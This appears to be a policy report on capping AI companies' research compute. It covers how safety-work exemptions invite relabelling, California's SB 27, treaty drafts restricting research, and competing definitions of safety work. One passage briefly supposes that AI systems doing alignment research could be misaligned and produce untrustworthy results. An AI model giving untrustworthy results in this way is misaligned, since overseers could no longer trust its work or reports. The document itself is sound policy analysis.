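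The company usually decides for itself which experiments to label as safety work. A regulator may see monthly totals, but only the company knows what its staff were trying to do with each experiment. Many experiments also have two accurate descriptions. For example, if a model grades research plans, a safety team could use the grades to catch deliberate errors, and a capability team could use them as training rewards. Before the limit, nobody at the company had to choose between these descriptions. Once the limit applies, describing an experiment as safety work keeps it from counting against the company's allowance.

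Relabelling doesn't require anyone to lie. If fifty teams each have a few doubtful projects and label them all "safety", the company's total may be far off even though its staff could defend every entry. An exemption can also influence which safety projects get money. Managers choosing between two real safety projects have a reason to prefer the one with the larger capability side effect, because the allowance does not count those gains. Hendrycks and Mazeika advised safety researchers to prefer projects with smaller capability side effects.

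### How much an exemption can hide

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, and the law lets it use 20 for capability work but exempts safety work. The company reports 20 units of capability work, 10 of safety work and 70 for serving customers, so it appears to be at the cap. If half of the reported safety work is really capability work, the true figure is 25 units, a quarter above the cap. If the company still reports 20 units of capability work but 30 of safety work, and half of the latter is mislabelled, the true figure is 35, three-quarters above the cap.

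The general formula is

True capability compute = *C* + *m* × *E*

where *C* is the capability compute that the company reports, *E* is the exempt compute, and *m* is the share of the exempt compute that is really capability work.

| Exempt compute (*E*) | Share that is really capability work (*m*) | True capability compute | Excess over the cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 20 | None |
| 10 | 50% | 25 | 25% |
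| 30 | 10% | 23 | 15% |
| 30 | 50% | 35 | 75% |
| 30 | 100% | 50 | 150% |

As the exempt category grows, a smaller share of it needs to be mislabelled for the company to exceed the cap by the same amount. With 30 exempt units, the company exceeds the cap by a quarter if one exempt unit in six is really capability work. A larger category also makes auditors' mistakes more serious. If an auditor's estimate of *m* is wrong by ten percentage points, the error is 1 unit when the company has 10 exempt units and 3 units when it has 30.

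A cap may slow the company down even if some capability work escapes it. If the company would have used 40 units for capability work without the law, using 25 is still a substantial cut, but if it uses 35, the cap has lost most of its effect.

These totals measure the compute used in research but not the value of its findings. Suppose a company uses a single mislabelled unit for experiments that reveal a training method needing 20% less compute for the same result. Its 20 permitted units can then do the work of 25, and will keep doing so after the experiments end. A few small projects could therefore weaken a cap as much as a large amount of relabelled training.

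### The cost to competitors and to safety researchers

A competitor that labels its work honestly has 20 units for capability work, while the company in the example has 25 or 35. If the competitor suspects this, it must either accept the disadvantage or interpret the definitions more broadly too.

A cap aims to end the prisoner's dilemma by binding everyone at once, but undetected relabelling can bring the dilemma back. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the dilemma as their opponents see it, with two states that could race to build AI as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is much more dangerous than these payoffs suggest,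 and that states can influence whether their rivals race. Companies under a cap could influence each other too, but only if they could check their competitors' labels.

Relabelling also hurts safety researchers. In the example with 10 exempt units, the public sees 10 units of safety work when there are only 5. A shortage like the one OpenAI's Superalignment team complained of would be harder to notice, because the company could point to a respectable total. Researchers inside the company would have to contradict its official figures to draw attention to it.

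A regulator that discovers widespread relabelling might require approval for each safety project or abolish the exemption. Either response would also affect researchers who had labelled their work honestly, and small teams would struggle most with the paperwork. The companies that abused the exemption would already have benefited from the extra capability work.

### How SB 27 would limit AI research

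California's Senate Bill 27 (SB 27), the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would write pacing into law. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues describe two main mechanisms in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), both of which would start on 1 April 2027. They support the bill and advised one of the groups sponsoring it.

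The bill's first mechanism is a compute cap. A "very large frontier developer" could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier AI research and development (R&D), which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. A developer falls into this category if it spent more than $1 billion on such R&D in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Becker said the bill would apply to the five companies moving fastest, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

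The other mechanism is a waiting period, which begins when a developer last changes the numerical weights of a model above the 10²⁵ threshold. Until the period ends, the developer could train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it, or run it for safety and security. But the developer could not use the model to automate frontier R&D, or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models.

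As introduced, the bill leaves its most important numbers blank: the percentage for the cap, the length of the waiting period, and the percentage of revenue that would set the largest fines. A cap of 50% would not slow a company that uses 40% of its compute for R&D, so the company would have no reason to relabel anything. A cap of 10% would force it to cut or relabel three-quarters of its R&D.

California's Office of Emergency Services could add further limits from July 2027, including a minimum amount of compute for safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News reports that the office would also review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

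### Where the safety label would matter in SB 27

Under the bill, developers would publish monthly reports that divide their compute among risk mitigation, R&D and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal. Moving an experiment from R&D to risk mitigation would lower the figure the cap is meant to limit. An experiment on how models learn from human feedback could fit under either heading, so its classification would depend on where the law draws the line. Proposed definitions of "capabilities activities", the uses of compute that count against a limit, are meant to settle such cases in advance.

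During the waiting period, a company could immediately run a new model on alignment research, where automated research can produce the largest side effects. For example, the model might discover a training method that makes other models more honest and also helps them learn faster. The company was allowed to run the model, but it might not be allowed to use the discovery in its next frontier model. This restriction on output is a useful safeguard because it can apply however the company labelled the original project, but the word "materially" weakens it. Lifland and colleagues think the bill describes the waiting period well but somewhat vaguely, and that it may need to be more specific to be enforceable.

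A minimum for safety compute would give some protection to safety teams, which could otherwise lose resources to other departments. It would also make the safety label more valuable. Suppose a company uses 25 units of compute for capability work and 5 for safety work, under a capability cap of 20 and a safety minimum of 10. To comply honestly, it would have to cut capability work by 5 units and increase safety work by 5. If it instead relabelled 5 units of capability work as safety, its reported figures would satisfy both rules without any change to its research.

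The threat of fines might discourage this. The maximum fine is $1 million or the unspecified percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day. A violation lasting a year could cost $365 million even if the percentage is tiny. But a company that expected a one in ten chance of being caught and fined that amount would expect to pay an average of only $36.5 million. That might not deter a company that spends billions of dollars a year on research, so the deterrent effect depends largely on the missing percentage. Independent verification of the reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

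### Other ways around the bill

Companies could also reduce their reported R&D without calling anything safety work. Lifland and colleagues worry most about the 10²⁵ threshold. Neither mechanism covers smaller models, so a company could do its AI research with models trained just below the threshold. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model below the threshold may be better than a larger one from several months earlier. The waiting period would then do little to slow automated research. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

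The same threshold affects which companies the cap covers, since only spending on models above it counts towards the $1 billion. A developer that moved enough of its R&D to smaller models might fall outside the cap. Frontier developers could also leave some R&D to startups, which could use the developers' models without a waiting period and without adding to the developers' totals. The law would fail if the results then reached the frontier developers.

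The bill also counts computing operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. A developer could choose the measurement method and assign chips to tasks in whatever way gives the smallest reported share for R&D. Lifland and colleagues add that this is unfair, since developers with a wider mix of chips have more options.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill but expects very good objections to its key provisions. A year earlier, he would not have endorsed such a bill because he feared that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks there is too little time to avoid that risk. He also reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, has mixed feelings about the bill because of its fractional compute cap. One problem is that such a cap rises with a company's total compute. If the company with 100 units doubled its total to 200 to serve more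 customers, a 20% cap would allow it 40 units of R&D instead of 20.

Lifland and colleagues think the bill may do too little and come too late. One of them gives even odds that AI systems will become superhuman AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the rules would start. They optimistically estimate that the bill could gain about a year, which they think would be very helpful for safety research and for reaching national or international agreements.

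Federal law could also block the bill. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Some California lawmakers want to go further than SB 27. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced on the same day that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. If such a moratorium exempted safety work, the safety label would be even more valuable to a company than under a cap, because without it the company could do none of the banned research.

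### Treaties that restrict research by its effects

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft of an agreement led by the United States and China. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would not. People could keep using existing models.

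The draft restricts research as well as training, because better methods would let developers build more capable models with the compute still allowed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what had previously taken 2.7 × 10²⁵.

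A closely related draft treaty appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its *Article VIII* restricts five kinds of research:

- improvements to the methods of creating frontier models that would make the models more capable, or make AI development or use more efficient
- methods for training models across scattered computers or on consumer hardware
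- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- better or more efficient chip designs

A new international agency would class each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Countries could allow controlled research, but they would have to monitor it and open it to the agency's review. They would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, teach or publish it.

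This draft defines restricted model-building research by its effects rather than its purpose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, was alignment research that also made models much more useful to customers. The draft could restrict an improvement like that whatever the researchers intended. Safety research that produced no such gain and fell under none of the other headings would need no exemption, because it would not be restricted.

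Somebody would still have to predict a project's effects. The draft gives that job to a research controls division within the agency, with a representative from each member country. Researchers could ask it where the boundaries lie, and it could move them as circumstances changed. This takes the decision away from the company that would profit from a generous answer. But the division would have to keep up with a fast-moving field, and researchers would have to reveal unfinished ideas to get a ruling. The division might also be overcautious, because it would be blamed for a dangerous project it had allowed but probably not for a useful one it had stopped.

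*Article IX* covers enforcement and would let the agency interview researchers, track where people with relevant experience work, and place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. Its examples of such organisations include projects "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research", a description that would fit much of the alignment research companies do today. An auditor who works alongside a team can ask why it chose an experiment and what it did with the result, which is much harder to learn from a monthly total.

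The same article would have each country set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries. An alignment team that stumbled on a more efficient training method could report it, and would not have broken the rules because it wasn't looking for one. The treaty is meant to contain such discoveries, which deals with capability side effects more directly than a rule about how to label projects.

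### The case for exempting safety work

The best argument for an exemption is that a slowdown should give safety research more time relative to capability research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that if AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the models at each level of capability before better ones replace them. So researchers can expect to make less progress on safety before reaching the next, more dangerous level.

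The company from the earlier example shows how much an exemption could add. Before any limit, it uses 40 units of compute a month for capability work and 10 for safety work, and it produces a new generation of models every six months. In this simplified example, its speed is proportional to its capability compute.

| Rule | Capability compute | Real safety compute | Months per generation | Safety compute per generation |
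|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 40 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Cap of 20, safety work exempt, honest labels | 20 | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Cap of 20, safety work exempt, half of it mislabelled | 25 | 5 | 9.6 | 48 |
| Cap of 25 on both kinds of work, in the old proportion | 20 | 5 | 12 | 60 |

If the company labels its work honestly, the exemption doubles the amount of safety work per generation. A single cap on both kinds of work gives society more time to adapt, but leaves safety researchers with the same compute per generation as before, assuming the company divides its allowance in the old proportion. But without an exemption, every unit of safety work takes a unit away from capability work, so a company under commercial pressure might cut its safety teams first.

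Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that safety researchers may also need the newest models, both to study and to help with the research. A rule that kept safety teams away from new models might leave them working on outdated problems. This supports the provision in SB 27 that lets companies use new models for safety during the waiting period, but it does not show that safety teams should be free to train new models of their own.

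Some safety research is useful only if companies can hold back a model. A test for dangerous capabilities achieves little if the company has to release the model whatever the result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this idea from a model proposed by Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a company's capabilities stay within the range it can handle. Safety research extends that range, testing shows how close the company is to the edge of the range, and restraint keeps the company within it. A limit on development that also halted safety research would provide restraint but delay the work that makes it safe to continue.

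### The case for having no exemption

Scher and colleagues think alignment is difficult enough to call for a much longer halt, perhaps lasting decades. They consider it an "irresponsible gamble" to rely on a short pause in which AI systems solve the problem. The first systems able to do such research might not be capable enough to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The systems might also be misaligned, so people could not trust their results. On this view, an exemption that lets companies build stronger AI systems to do safety research would allow what the agreement is meant to prevent.

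Their draft would make explicit exceptions for narrow AI systems with a specific use, such as self-driving cars. Governments can recognise a self-driving car by what it does, but they would have to judge whether research qualifies for a safety exemption by what the researchers intend or might discover.

Simple rules also matter more between countries that distrust each other. Carlsmith observes that a complete halt is easier to design than one that allows alignment research. If Chinese inspectors found an American laboratory training a model for "alignment research", they would have to decide whether to believe the description, and American inspectors would have the same problem in China. A rule that banned the training run whatever its purpose would leave less to argue about.

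How much the restrictions would hinder safety research depends on how much of it can be done with older models. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only when conditions were much safer, and one possible condition is that alignment researchers have a record of success over many years. They would have to build that record using existing models and the smaller training runs that the agreement allows. That is more plausible if, as Hendrycks and Mazeika think, many important problems don't require new models. But if the hardest problems appear only in stronger models, researchers could meet the condition without having worked on them.

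For a cap like California's, the choice depends largely on how much relabelling the regulator can prevent. In the example above, the exemption provides more safety work per generation than the single cap as long as less than 40% of the exempt compute is really capability work. Above 40%, the single cap provides more, provided that the company keeps its old division between safety and capability work. The 40% figure comes from invented numbers and would differ for another company. But a regulator that cannot tell whether the mislabelled share is 10% or 60% cannot know whether its exemption helps safety research.

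## Defining which work counts as safety work

A regulator cannot measure how much exempt compute a company has mislabelled as safety work until somebody defines safety work. Researchers' own usage is little help, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini found no consensus in practice about what makes a research topic part of AI safety. The people who draft a law or a pledge therefore have to choose a definition, which they can base on the work's purpose, its effect or the type of activity.

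A definition by purpose includes any work that people do to make AI safer. A definition by effect includes only work that does not make AI more capable, whatever the researchers intended. A definition by activity lists in advance which kinds of work count. For example, it might always include running a filter for dangerous requests and never include training a larger model.

Suppose a company trains a model to find errors in computer code and calls this oversight research. A regulator using a definition by purpose would need the project's plans and some way to test whether the company followed them. Under a definition by effect, the regulator would need to know whether the company's models became better at programming as a result. Under a definition by activity, it might need to know only that the company trained a new model.

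### Purpose and the whaling judgment

International law has already dealt with a research exemption that critics saw as cover for a restricted activity. The whaling convention of 1946 lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and exempts whaling under a valid permit from its limits. In 1982, the commission that administers the convention adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected at first but withdrew its objection in 1986, and the following season it began a research programme in the Antarctic called JARPA. Over 18 years, the programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales. Its successor, JARPA II, began in 2005 with plans to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year.

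Australia took Japan to court in 2010, arguing that JARPA II, Japan's Antarctic whaling programme, was not for purposes of scientific research. Japan replied that the government issuing a permit was best placed to evaluate the programme. In *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), the International Court of Justice ruled that whether a programme is for scientific research cannot depend simply on that government's perception.

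The International Court of Justice did not try to define scientific research. Australia had proposed four criteria: achievable objectives that would help conserve and manage whales, appropriate methods, peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The court thought these largely described good research rather than what the words of the convention meant. It accepted that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research, but it treated the words "for purposes of" as a separate condition, so a programme could involve real science and still fall outside the exemption.

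To apply this condition, the court considered whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. It expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its decision to issue the permits. It did not assess how important the aims were or whether Japan had chosen the best way to pursue them. By the end of the hearings, Japan had accepted that its decision should be "objectively reasonable".

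This approach let the court avoid deciding what officials really wanted. Officials could have other motives without disqualifying the programme, but those motives could not justify killing more whales than the research required. The court also found that selling meat from whales killed for research did not alone prove that the research was a pretext, because the convention allowed such sales. However, a government could not kill more whales than was reasonable for the research in order to fund it.

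JARPA II failed because of its scale. The court accepted that researchers could not obtain some of the data without killing whales. But the planned catch of minke whales was about twice that of JARPA's last years, and the court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether other methods could replace some of the killing. UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014) reports that the court also criticised the programme for having no end date, producing little science, and not cooperating with related research. The court ordered Japan to revoke its permits for JARPA II (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2014). The ruling left the exemption in place, so a better-designed programme could still qualify.

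### Applying the court's test to an AI company

Most of the court's considerations have a counterpart in AI research. The judgment was not about AI, so the comparisons below are extrapolations from it.

| What the court considered | Counterpart for an AI safety project |
|---|---|
| Whether Japan had studied non-lethal methods | Whether the team considered an older model, or a method with a smaller capability side effect |
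| How Japan chose its sample sizes | How the team decided how much compute it needed |
| The planned catch and the actual catch | The planned compute and the compute used |
| The programme's time frame | Whether the project has an end date or intermediate goals |
| The programme's scientific output | What the project has found out about safety |
| Cooperation with related research | Whether the team works with other safety researchers |

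Suppose the company with the error-finding model planned to use 2 units of compute but used 12, then sold the finished model to programmers. Under the court's approach, the sale would not prove that the project was a pretext. But the company would have to explain how the 10 extra units served the stated aim of catching errors, and strong sales would not count as an explanation. A regulator could ask for this explanation without accusing anyone of lying, which helps considerably when managers have mixed motives.

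The test works less well for research that advances capabilities as a side effect. A project passes if its size is sensible for its aim, however much it advances capabilities. The original research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would probably have passed, since learning from human judgement was a reasonable way to study how to make models do what people want. The whaling exemption also allows some of the harm the moratorium is meant to prevent, but each permit covers a limited number of whales, whereas a company can apply a better training method to every model it builds afterwards.

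A company could also make the test easier to pass by choosing a broad aim. The court took JARPA II's stated aims as given, and one of them was to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem. If a company's stated aim is "models that reliably do what people intend", almost any amount of training could seem reasonable. A regulator would probably have to require narrower aims before the work begins, such as reducing a particular kind of error by a particular amount.

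Evidence and speed are further problems. The court could compare Japan's catch with the target numbers in the research plan Japan had submitted. An AI company runs experiments on its own computers, often without publishing a plan. The judgment also came more than eight years after JARPA II began. A committee of scientists reviewed research permits throughout that time, but it could not make binding decisions and generally did not adopt the majority view when its members disagreed. A regulator with binding powers could act much sooner, but it would still need time to study each project, so it could realistically review only a company's largest safety projects and perhaps a sample of the rest.

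### Effect and Dean and Larsen's rule

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute and move much of it away from capability research and development (R&D). The paper counts compute as capability compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", whatever the purpose of the work and even if the work also improves safety. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of this.

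The rule also counts compute used to serve customers towards the capability total if the company trains its next model on the resulting conversations. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is not pacing, capability work takes 66% of compute, including 2 percentage points from customer use that feeds back into training.

Dean and Larsen's rule is much stricter than Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule for choosing safety research, which a method can pass despite a capability side effect. The hypothetical model D, whose safety work also raised capability by 10 points, would pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, those 10 points would make the compute behind model D count as capability compute. That would not make the work safetywashing, because the rule is meant to limit the speed of AI development, which excellent safety research can increase.

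Separating a project's purpose from its classification lets a company report the project's compute as capability compute without admitting that its safety claims were false. It also lets a regulator reclassify a project without questioning the researchers' sincerity. If classification depends on purpose, every reclassification implies that the company misdescribed the project.

Dean and Larsen use three different thresholds. They count work with "any" positive effect on capabilities as capability compute, define non-capabilities R&D as having "minimal" capability effects, and define safety-related internal use of models as having no "significant" ones. These thresholds can classify the same project differently. Suppose an interpretability project gives engineers a hint that makes training 0.1% more efficient. The project counts as capability work under the first threshold because the effect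 is positive, but the effect is probably also minimal, which would exempt the project under the second.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the boundary has many edge cases, but argue that the exact definition matters little as long as companies cannot use exempt internal compute in ways that have large effects on capabilities. This standard seems more workable than one that rules out any effect. Under the stricter rule, even a test for dangerous capabilities might count as capability work, because it shows the company where its model is weak. In a copy of the proposal on the blog of their organisation, the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they published quickly because of the urgency and are "not very confident in any given detail".

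Defining safety work by its effect also requires prediction, because somebody has to classify the work before its effects are known. Companies might publish disclosures every two weeks, but a project's effect on capabilities may not appear for months. When interpretability researchers described induction heads, they could not have known that other researchers would use the idea to design a new kind of language model.

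A regulator could correct the prediction later by moving an exempt project's compute into the capability total if a company used the project's result in training a frontier model. That would discourage companies from using safety research to get around the limit on capability compute. But it would also discourage them from adopting a training method that made their models both safer and more capable, since doing so would use up some of their allowance.

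A company could run the two-copy experiment for its largest projects, but it could hardly do so for the thousands of jobs that run on its chips each week. The result would also depend on the choice of capability measure, as it did for InstructGPT. Dean and Larsen would instead have AI systems and people classify the jobs from records. Those records mostly show what kind of work each job involved, so anyone who applies the rule at scale will in practice sort work by type.

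### Activities and Westover and Sheffield's classification

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a standard classification for laws or voluntary commitments that limit the compute companies use to improve capabilities. They set three requirements:

1. A substantial cut in the compute spent on "capabilities activities" should substantially slow AI progress.
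2. This should remain true even if companies change or reframe their work to avoid the label.
3. The classification should be fairly simple to apply, so that reasonable experts largely agree on where an activity belongs.

The third requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. Two experts may disagree about how much a new way of grading essays will improve the next model but still agree that the company is training a model with it. The classification requires agreement only on whether the company is using the method in training, so it can work even when nobody knows how large the effect is.

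Westover and Sheffield point out that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity, would meet all three requirements. They still prefer to exclude some work, because companies could then use their remaining compute to improve safety and outsiders would keep their access to AI models. That access spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

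The proposal thus counts work towards the limit by default, with exceptions that include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". The word "narrow" prevents the safety category from covering everything that a company describes as safety. On a natural reading, a filter that recognises questions about making weapons is narrow because it has little use outside its purpose, while a method that makes models better at judging any kind of answer is not. The product category would need a similar restriction, since a company could otherwise describe a general improvement in coding as work on its coding product.

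Some work will still be hard to place, and Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss work that speeds up AI. They give no figure for how strong this preference should be, but simple arithmetic shows what it implies. Let *p* be the probability that a project really advances capabilities, and suppose that wrongly exempting such a project does *k* times as much harm as wrongly counting a harmless one. Counting the project is then the better choice if

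*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

A regulator can wrongly exempt capability work or wrongly deny an exemption to safety work. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the regulator should treat a project as capability work when it is more likely than not to advance capabilities. If a wrong exemption is four times as harmful as a wrong denial, the regulator should do so when the chance is greater than one in five. Many sincere safety projects would exceed that threshold.

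Westover and Sheffield also treat work as negligible if it uses only a very small share of a company's compute, so how the definition classifies such work is not very important to them. This saves effort and lets researchers run small experiments without worrying about how they are classified. But companies could exploit this by dividing a large project into many small ones, so a regulator would have to add related projects together.

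A more basic objection is that a small experiment can have a large effect if it reveals a more efficient training method. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that pacing is much more effective if it slows software improvements as well as training runs. Otherwise, companies accumulate unused improvements, which rivals could steal or which could cause a burst of progress when training resumes. Westover and Sheffield's approach still helps if most such discoveries take many experiments, because together these would use a noticeable amount of compute, but it would fail if a few researchers could make important discoveries with very little compute.

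If the classification proves too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest removing "narrow safety activities", "narrow product development" or both from the list of exceptions. Without the safety exception, safety research would count against the limit like any other research. The risk of losing the exception might encourage companies to label their work honestly, but the incentive is weak because a company that abuses the exception keeps all the gains, while every company shares the loss.

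Activity lists also go out of date. Rubrics were first used to test models and later to train them, so a list that always exempted "writing rubrics" would have opened a loophole with no change in its wording. A list that covers everything by default works better when uses change, because new kinds of work are covered until someone exempts them.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, takes the opposite approach. It would specify which automated AI R&D activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company exceeded a threshold, policy would encourage it to move resources from those activities into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. This would interfere with much less research, but a company could continue any risky work that the authorities had not yet thought to list. The authorities would also still have to define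 which research makes automation safer.

Dean and Larsen's proposal appeared on the same day as Westover and Sheffield's classification, and both pairs of authors prefer a strict boundary. Their agreement is weak evidence of a wider consensus, because Larsen commented on drafts of the classification.

### Six projects under three definitions

The table below applies the definitions to six kinds of project. The purpose column uses the whaling court's test, the effect column uses Dean and Larsen's rule with its looser threshold, and the activity column uses Westover and Sheffield's approach. Two cells follow almost directly from Dean and Larsen, who list classifiers that check for misuse as a separate category and training more capable models as capability work. The other cells are this report's reading of the definitions, and the people who proposed them might disagree.

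| Project | By purpose | By effect | By activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a misuse classifier, which blocks dangerous requests | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Testing a finished model for dangerous capabilities | Safety | Safety, unless the results guide training | Safety |
| Interpretability research on an existing model | Safety | Safety, unless the findings are likely to improve new models | Probably safety |
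| Training a commercial model on human feedback | Safety, if the amount of training fits a stated safety aim | Capability | Capability, unless it counts as narrow product development |
| Developing a new oversight method | Safety | Capability, if the method can supply better training rewards | Doubtful, and therefore capability |
| Training an automated alignment researcher | Safety | Capability | Capability |

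A company could get all six projects exempted under the definition by purpose if it kept each to a reasonable size, so that definition is most useful for catching projects that are larger than they need to be. Suppose a company ran a coding test on ten million problems and kept the answers, when ten thousand problems would have given a reliable result. The activity would be on the safe list, but the scale would make sense only if the company wanted the answers for training.

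The definitions by effect and by activity agree on most of the table, but for different reasons. For interpretability, a regulator using effects has to guess what engineers will do with the findings, while one using activities can check that the team studied an existing model and did not train a new one. The activity test is easier to apply, but it is more likely to be wrong in an important case, because the activity looks the same whether or not it leads to a better design for language models.

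Some rows would change if the company divided the project differently. Using an existing model to look for flaws in alignment experiments is a much smaller step than training a new model to do research, and might well qualify as narrow safety work, depending on what the model produced. A company could also separate the part of human-feedback training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests from the part that makes it generally helpful. But a single training run often does both, and a company free to divide the compute between them would have a reason to assign most of it to refusals.

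### The costs of strictness and leniency

Safety researchers consider some of the last three projects in the table, such as automated alignment research, especially valuable. A strict definition counts such work against the limit, so a company may drop it.

The company from the earlier examples shows how much depends on that response. Its capability work is capped at 20 units. It also does 4 units of clear safety work, such as running dangerous-capability tests, and 6 units of doubtful work, such as developing oversight methods. The doubtful work is all sincere, but each unit also advances capabilities half as much as a unit of ordinary capability research. As before, 40 units of capability research would produce a new generation of models in six months, and the speed of progress is proportional to the amount of work.

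| Treatment of doubtful work | Ordinary capability research | Safety work | Months per generation | Safety compute per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 20 | 10 | 10.4 | 104 |
| Counted, and the company drops it | 20 | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| Counted, and the company cuts capability research instead | 14 | 10 | 14.1 | 141 |

The strict definition slows development more in both cases, but it produces either the most safety work per generation or the least, depending on which work the company gives up. Commercial pressure makes the company more likely to drop the doubtful safety work. A legal minimum for safety compute might not prevent this, because the company could meet it by doing more of the clear safety work, even if its researchers thought the doubtful projects were more useful.

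Leniency looks fairly good in this example partly because the company is honest. If all 6 doubtful units were capability work presented as safety work, exempting them would leave only 37 units of real safety compute per generation, less than under the strict definition. A company that saw the regulator accept doubtful projects would also have a reason to propose more of them, so the category would probably grow beyond 6 units.

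Reviewers who judge such projects individually will also come under pressure to approve them. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises this concern about a different scheme, in which auditors decide whether a company has shown that a model is safe. Westover expects unprincipled judgements and commercial pressure to produce "a sort of safetywashing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. The same could happen with reviewers deciding whether an oversight method is "really" safety research. Westover still wants safety work to continue in ways that "don't improve capabilities too much", a more lenient standard than a ban on any effect on capabilities.

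The downside of a strict definition depends on whether enough useful safety work has small side effects. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a relevant economic model. In it, a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe without hurting customers too much or delaying any capability too long. Extra compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research.

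In the main version of the model, the company diverts the extra compute from customers and uses more of it early. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. The probabilities depend on Gan's assumptions about how safety research reduces risk, so they are not forecasts. But they suggest that safety research could grow a great deal without using any of a company's allowance for capability work.

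That possibility means a strict definition would do less harm to safety research. In Dean and Larsen's example, pacing reduces capability work from 66% of compute to 20%, while non-capabilities R&D grows from 4% to 11%. A safety team that lost its doubtful projects would have almost three times as much compute for the others. But the extra compute would help little if the remaining projects were mostly routine or the team ran out of good ideas for them.

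One of Gan's results also favours caution about counting doubtful work as safety research. A company that allocates compute by fixed shares loses little by committing to those shares before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless safety research also advances capabilities. A strict definition should keep most research of that kind out of the exempt share, but a lenient one could let in a lot, and the company could then lose more by committing early than it expected.

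A rule could combine the definitions to reduce these drawbacks. A list of activities would settle the clear cases, and doubtful work would count as capability work unless the company showed that it had little effect on capabilities. For a large project, the company could show this with the two-copy experiment. The regulator could then apply the whaling court's test to the exempt projects that used the most compute, and ask the company to justify their scale. This rule would put the burden of proof on the company, which knows most about its own research, much as the court expected Japan to explain its permits.

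Some valuable projects would still not qualify, because their effect on capabilities is large. For these, a regulator could limit what the company does with the results. SB 27 would take a similar approach to the output of new models during its waiting period. An automated alignment project might receive an exemption on condition that the company did not use the project's discoveries to train more capable models. The condition would be easiest to enforce for a method that leaves clear traces in a training run, and hardest for an idea that a researcher could remember and mention to a colleague.

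## Recording and auditing how compute is used

Once a rule defines safety work, someone must apply the definition to the thousands of jobs that run on a company's chips. A compute allocation disclosure is a published account of how a developer divides its compute among different uses. Outsiders have little reason to trust the totals alone, so proposals for these disclosures also call for detailed records and an independent auditor.

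Companies already make claims that such records could confirm. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing their reinforcement learning training to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Audited records would show how much that training slowed and what the companies used the chips for instead.

### Logging every job

Dean and Larsen call their proposal Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. A company would log its jobs, classify them and publish the totals, and a third-party auditor would verify the result.

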